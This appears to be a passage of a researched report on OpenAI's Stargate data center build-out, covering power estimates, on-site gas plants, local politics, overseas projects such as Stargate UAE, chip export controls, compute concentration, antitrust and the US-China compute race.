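Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch assumes a PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. Abilene's PUE is about 1.43.

If a company discloses how many chips it uses, Epoch can calculate IT power more reliably by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip and adding 14% for other equipment. Permits provide a further check, since air permits list backup generators and gas turbines and sometimes include blueprints.

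Six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building at Abilene, which would put the campus at 1.1 to 1.5 GW. Epoch settled on 147 MW, based on 103 MW of IT power per building. Oracle's September statement supports that IT figure, since the 618 MW it gave is exactly six times 103 MW.

Other sites have fewer sources. Epoch estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so a site listed at 1 GW could well be 0.7 or 1.4 GW. Misidentifying equipment can produce a larger error. At a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, Epoch initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Most of the surveyed sites have no cooling equipment to count yet, so their figures depend on plans described in company statements and permits.

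Estimating when buildings start operating has been the bigger problem at Abilene, because a satellite image can show a finished roof but not whether the chips under it are working. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI counted four buildings as operational. Oracle's post about 200 MW appeared five days later, and Epoch halved its estimate to 0.3 GW the next day. Epoch had also forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, which takes seven buildings, but Oracle had delivered only six by September.

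Epoch probably underestimates the sites' costs. It assumes that every site costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $12 billion for construction. That comes to about $10 billion for construction in Abilene, but Crusoe's chief executive has put the financing for that campus at $15 billion.

### Why builders use on-site gas

A data center that draws a gigawatt or more can face a long wait for a grid connection. Builders avoid the wait by generating their own power, and they planned to do so with natural gas at three or more of the seven surveyed sites.

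The hurry is due to the size of the contracts. Oracle's agreement with OpenAI is worth about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, so a year's delay on a site with 1.4 GW of computers would hold back almost $19 billion of revenue.

Shackelford County has the largest of these plants so far. On 19 November 2026, Texas gave the power company VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026). The new permit replaced one for 210 engines totaling 709 MW, about a third of the capacity Epoch thinks the campus will need.

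The new Shackelford plant will have 1.8 watts of generating capacity for every watt that reaches a computer, compared with 1.25 in Pike County. One likely reason is that the Pike County plants will connect to the grid, which can help cover an outage, while Shackelford needs its own spare engines.

Neither VoltaGrid nor Vantage has published a price for the plant. The gas plant planned in Pike County costs about $3.6 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate Shackelford's would cost around $9 billion. This estimate is rough because engines and turbines differ in price. It is less than half the revenue that a year's delay would hold back, although fuel would add to the cost.

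A campus that runs on a gas plant also depends on the plant's permit. Vantage was constructing all ten buildings while VoltaGrid had permission to power fewer than half of them, according to *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026). If Texas had refused the second permit, most of the campus would have had no power supply.

The New Mexico developers first planned to build two gas microgrids, which are small, self-contained power networks, but now plan to use up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy. The cells usually run on natural gas, which they convert to electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it. The site has no public plan to connect to the grid, according to Cleanview, the data center tracker that publishes Thomas's newsletter.

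Gas also adds to pollution. A handful of very large projects in Texas would emit more than 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about as much as a mid-sized industrialized country, according to *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (Baddour, 2026). *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (The Texas Tribune, 2026) reported that state regulators were letting data centers start up hundreds of new pollution sources without public notice or environmental review. But many of the planned gas plants may never run. Texas data centers hold permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power, and only about 3 GW of that is operating or under construction.

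### Local opposition and the November 2026 elections

Doña Ana County approved Project Jupiter in September 2025 after months of local opposition. Residents of Saline Township were still fighting the Michigan campus in 2026, and Lordstown has banned any further data centers. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a national Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of US adults opposed AI data centers in their area. It also cites a national Pew survey from that summer in which 54% thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January.

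Opponents worry mainly about water and electricity bills. Semafor's *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers’ energy prices* (2026) notes that the effect on bills is contested. In some places, lower property taxes make up for higher electricity prices. A large new customer can also reduce other people's bills by paying a share of the utility's fixed costs. But if the utility builds power plants and lines for a data center that closes or never opens, the remaining customers may have to pay for them.

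OpenAI promised in January 2026 that Stargate sites would cover their own energy costs. In Wisconsin, the developers agreed to pay for all the power infrastructure through a special electricity rate, and the partners will spend at least $175 million on local infrastructure and water restoration. In Michigan, the project pays for its own batteries. OpenAI also points to construction jobs, local tax revenue and training programs, the first planned for Abilene.

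Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, announced in August that OpenAI would follow the state's standards for data centers, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Abbott Says OpenAI Commits to Comply with Texas Data Center Standards* (2026). In September, Abbott ordered the state's environmental regulator to pause all data center permits, but construction that already had permits could continue. Industrial Info Resources, in *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion in Active Data Center*, expected the pause to have little effect.

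Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a longer pause until Texas had stricter rules. The regulator started issuing permits again on 16 November, while Abbott was still in office. The consumer group Public Citizen complained in *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) that the regulator had not told the public. VoltaGrid received its Shackelford permit on 19 November. Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027, has said that a governor cannot stop data centers that already have permits, so the Shackelford plant is probably safe.

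Nationally, Democrats won both houses of Congress on a platform that included curbs on data center construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure. Two days later, on 5 November, OpenAI published a longer list of commitments, which Deutscher (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. OpenAI said it would:

- provide financial assurances to protect other customers if a project is late or canceled
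- cut its power use when the grid is under strain
- stop asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, except for narrow matters such as security and trade secrets
- publish building plans and noise forecasts before construction starts
- report on each site every year

OpenAI said it was already working on the pledges before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*). The company also asked lawmakers to make some of them compulsory for the whole industry.

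OpenAI's pledge to pay for power covers future campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). OpenAI owns none of the seven surveyed sites or the one in Pike County, so under that wording people living near them would have to rely on the January promise and whatever terms their utility has agreed with the developer.

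## Projects abroad, control of compute and the race with China

OpenAI also uses the Stargate name for data centers in other countries. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a program that offers to help governments build AI infrastructure in their own countries. The largest project by far is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

### Stargate UAE

President Trump and his Emirati counterpart attended the unveiling of a planned data center campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The campus would have 5 GW of capacity, starting with a 1 GW data center, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls the company. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and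 the network equipment maker Cisco as G42's partners in the project.

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of that campus and costs about $30 billion. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 MW was due in 2026. On 23 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site as under construction, so the first 200 MW had probably not opened. Epoch expects the site to reach its full 1 GW of IT power in early 2028, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as in Abilene. G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

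The other 4 GW may end up elsewhere. After US and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location, which had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where US troops are stationed.

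Emirati officials are now revising the plan, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources. The first phase should go ahead with extra protection against air attack. The rest would become a network of data centers around the country, some of them underground and the most sensitive perhaps inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" but that the details were under continuous review.

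The full 5 GW would also strain the power supply. It could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

### Export licenses and the risk of diversion

Until July 2026, Nvidia needed a US license to sell its best chips to G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Epoch also cites reported agreements that would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 advanced chips a year. If each chip had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, like those in Abilene, a year's allowance would fill an eighth of the site. Newer chips would fill it faster, but the allowance looked small for a campus due in 2028.

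On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for the UAE government and for approved companies, including G42 and its subsidiary Core42, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The department cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran and its investments in the United States, which the department valued at more than $1 trillion.

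MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor among Stargate's founders, did not get the full exemption. The department promised only to "favorably review" license applications involving it. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the risks to national security. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) also points to a possible conflict of interest, because MGX had invested $2 billion using a cryptocurrency issued by a company tied to Trump's family.

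Supporters of selling the chips argue that the sales tie a rich country to American technology. In exchange for access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's US data centers. Some supporters of such deals also argue that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from China, but this argument is weak for a site of this size because Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, produces only a small fraction of what Nvidia does.

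Gulf hosts also gain influence over OpenAI, because a company that needs their money and electricity has less room to refuse them. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, OpenAI signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi in the fall of 2026, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

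Opponents worry that chips will reach China through the UAE, as they appear to have done through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz concludes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that the gap fits large-scale smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* quotes an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in those two years.

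Still, stealing chips from a working campus is harder than diverting servers in transit, and OpenAI would notice if thousands of chips went offline. Chinese customers could more easily rent computing time remotely, without moving any chips. Location verification, a set of methods for establishing where a chip is, would help prevent smuggling but not remote access. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, assesses how well these methods work and what they would cost.

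The two security concerns conflict, because a network of scattered sites is harder to destroy with missiles but inspectors would have more places to check.

### Norway, the United Kingdom and Argentina

The other foreign projects are much smaller, and OpenAI has pulled back from two of them. In July 2025 it announced Stargate Norway, a 230 MW site near Narvik to be built by the British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker. The plan was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips there by the end of 2026. Stargate UK, also with Nscale, followed in September and was planned to start with up to 8,000 chips. OpenAI reportedly paused the British project in April 2026 over energy costs and regulation, and Microsoft reportedly took the Norwegian capacity that OpenAI had been expected to rent.

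Stargate Argentina has not progressed beyond a letter of intent, which OpenAI and the developer Sur Energy signed in October 2025. The planned site in Patagonia would have a capacity of up to 500 MW and cost up to $25 billion. In May 2026, Argentina's economy ministry said it had received no formal application for the project under its incentive program for large investments.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

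The seven US sites that Epoch surveyed in April would hold about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much compute as chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The share of the world's AI compute that OpenAI will soon control depends partly on whether control means owning chips or using them.

The owner of the chips decides who gets them when a contract ends and bears the loss if they become obsolete, while the user decides what runs on them during the contract. The owner and user can be competitors, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center belonging to Musk's xAI.

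OpenAI owns almost none of the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts Stargate's chips as Oracle's, because it assigns rented compute to the cloud company. The largest owners are the five US hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

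The table compares ownership with use at the end of 2025. The figures for use come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the combined figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is the hyperscalers' 71% minus Google's and Meta's shares.

| Company | Owned (million H100-equivalents) | Used for its frontier AI work (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 1.6 |
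| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined | about 7 | No estimate |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.2 |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the ownership figures include chips that were sold but not yet running. OpenAI's apparent lead over Google DeepMind is also well within the margin of error. Epoch's range is 1.3 to 2.2 million for OpenAI and 1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind.

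OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the compute in operation worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The estimate excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Counting those chips would add around 25% to OpenAI's total, although OpenAI does not control them.

### Why 20 million is not a forecast of OpenAI's share

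The comparison sets sites expected to be complete around the end of 2028 against the world's total compute in 2025, which has since grown a great deal. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the 60 or so largest AI data centers held about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of deployed compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, more than twice the planned 20 million.

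Global capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Three years of such growth from the end of 2025 would give:

20 million × 3.3³ ≈ 720 million H100-equivalents

The seven sites would then hold just under 3% of the world's compute. A more cautious estimate starts from the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents added in 2025 and assumes annual additions keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the recent pace. The world total would then be about 345 million H100-equivalents, and the seven sites would hold about 6% of it. If world compute only doubled each year, their share would be an eighth.

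OpenAI's own share could be much larger than any of these figures, because the seven sites provide only part of its computing capacity. It also rents capacity from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and has leased the Pike County campus in Ohio.

Epoch illustrates how fast compute could become concentrated. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster each year than the world total. They would double their share in two and a half years and use about 80% within five. Epoch doubts they can keep up that pace for long. Spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and once the two labs use most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as the supply does.

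Stargate concentrates the use of compute more than its ownership, and OpenAI is one of several companies doing this. Smaller customers may already be affected. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

### The competition-law argument

Madhavi Singh, a competition-law scholar, argued in *Stargate or StarGatekeepers?* that the joint venture deserved antitrust scrutiny. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US law on mergers, prohibits deals, including joint ventures, that may substantially lessen competition.

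The January 2025 announcement raised several possible concerns for competition regulators. Oracle and Microsoft both had roles in the project, although they compete to rent out computing power. Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI and its rivals, also had a role. When chips are scarce, a supplier with a stake in one customer's success has a reason to serve that customer first. Firms that share a very large project may also compete less hard elsewhere, even without an agreement to do so.

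The strongest reply is that Stargate created competition in cloud computing, where OpenAI is a customer, and ended the company's dependence on Microsoft, which also sold competing AI products. By 2026 OpenAI had at least five large suppliers, and Oracle had become a much more serious competitor in the cloud market.

Both arguments weakened when the joint company failed to start work, which left little for a merger regulator to examine. The contracts that replaced it raise narrower questions. Nvidia guarantees part of OpenAI's rent in Ohio, and in return the campus will use almost only Nvidia's AI hardware. That condition shuts rival chip makers out of one of the largest sites ever planned for as long as it lasts. A court would consider how much of the whole market such agreements cover. OpenAI also buys chips from AMD and Broadcom, which makes it harder to show that Nvidia has closed the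 market to others.

### Does the build-out secure a US lead over China?

When OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, it promised that the project would "secure American leadership in AI". The United States already had a very large lead in compute. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

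Epoch's ownership data give China a smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure covers chips that Chinese companies bought openly, but not smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Individual data centers also show the gap. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Abilene has over 12 times as much compute on less than five times the power, because Nvidia's chips perform far more computation per watt.

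China cannot easily make enough AI chips of its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be around 1% if Huawei cannot get foreign high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

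Chip exports allowed by the US could narrow the gap faster than Huawei's production. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, has estimated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records do not confirm that any were delivered. If all of them were H200s, which match the H100 in operations per second, they would nearly double the computing power that Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025.

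Stargate matters less to the race with China than the export rules do. It adds to an already large US lead in computing power, and Chinese companies could not soon match even the existing US data centers.

### What a lead in compute is worth

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the compute figures. Several of the best are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own machines. One of these, GLM 5.3, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in Epoch's tests, at a cost of about $1,000 each. It worked without human help, using published security fixes that had not yet reached users.

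Part of the explanation may be distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). If the official is right, American data centers are also helping to improve Chinese models.

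Better methods can also substitute for chips. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Running at 40% of peak speed, the chips on the full Abilene campus could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day and a half.

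Large data centers are still useful. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments. OpenAI's use of its chips fits that account. In 2025 it used about half its compute for research and training and half to answer users, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs.

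China's shortage of compute therefore probably hurts it most by limiting how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, which also leaves them less money for chips. This gives the United States a real lead, but a Chinese lab can still release a strong model a few months later.

### Pressure to race, and oversight

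The argument about China worries many people who work on AI safety, because developers have less time to test their models if each country treats the other's data centers as a reason to build more. OpenAI itself favored a gradual transition to AGI in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), partly to avoid a "compute overhang", a stock of spare chips that would let a new method scale up suddenly. When reports appeared in early 2024 that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars for chip production, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that this undercut OpenAI's safety strategy. The same objection applies to Stargate, which also adds to the supply of computing power.

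OpenAI needs to multiply its revenue to pay for the computing capacity it has ordered, which makes holding back a model for safety reasons more expensive. But if it paused training, it could still use the chips to serve existing models or do safety research.

Large sites may be easier for regulators to monitor. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can monitor compute more easily than data or algorithms, because chips are physical, countable and made by very few companies. A gigawatt campus is especially hard to hide from satellites.

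Monitoring the largest sites would miss most of the world's compute, since the top 60 held only 27% of it in July 2026. Satellite images also cannot show whether a site is training a model or running a chatbot. To find out, regulators need either access to the operator's records or rules that require the company to report it.

Many such rules depend on the size of the training run. For example, California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold, a regulator who counts only operations could overlook some of the most capable systems, regardless of the size of the data centers they run in.
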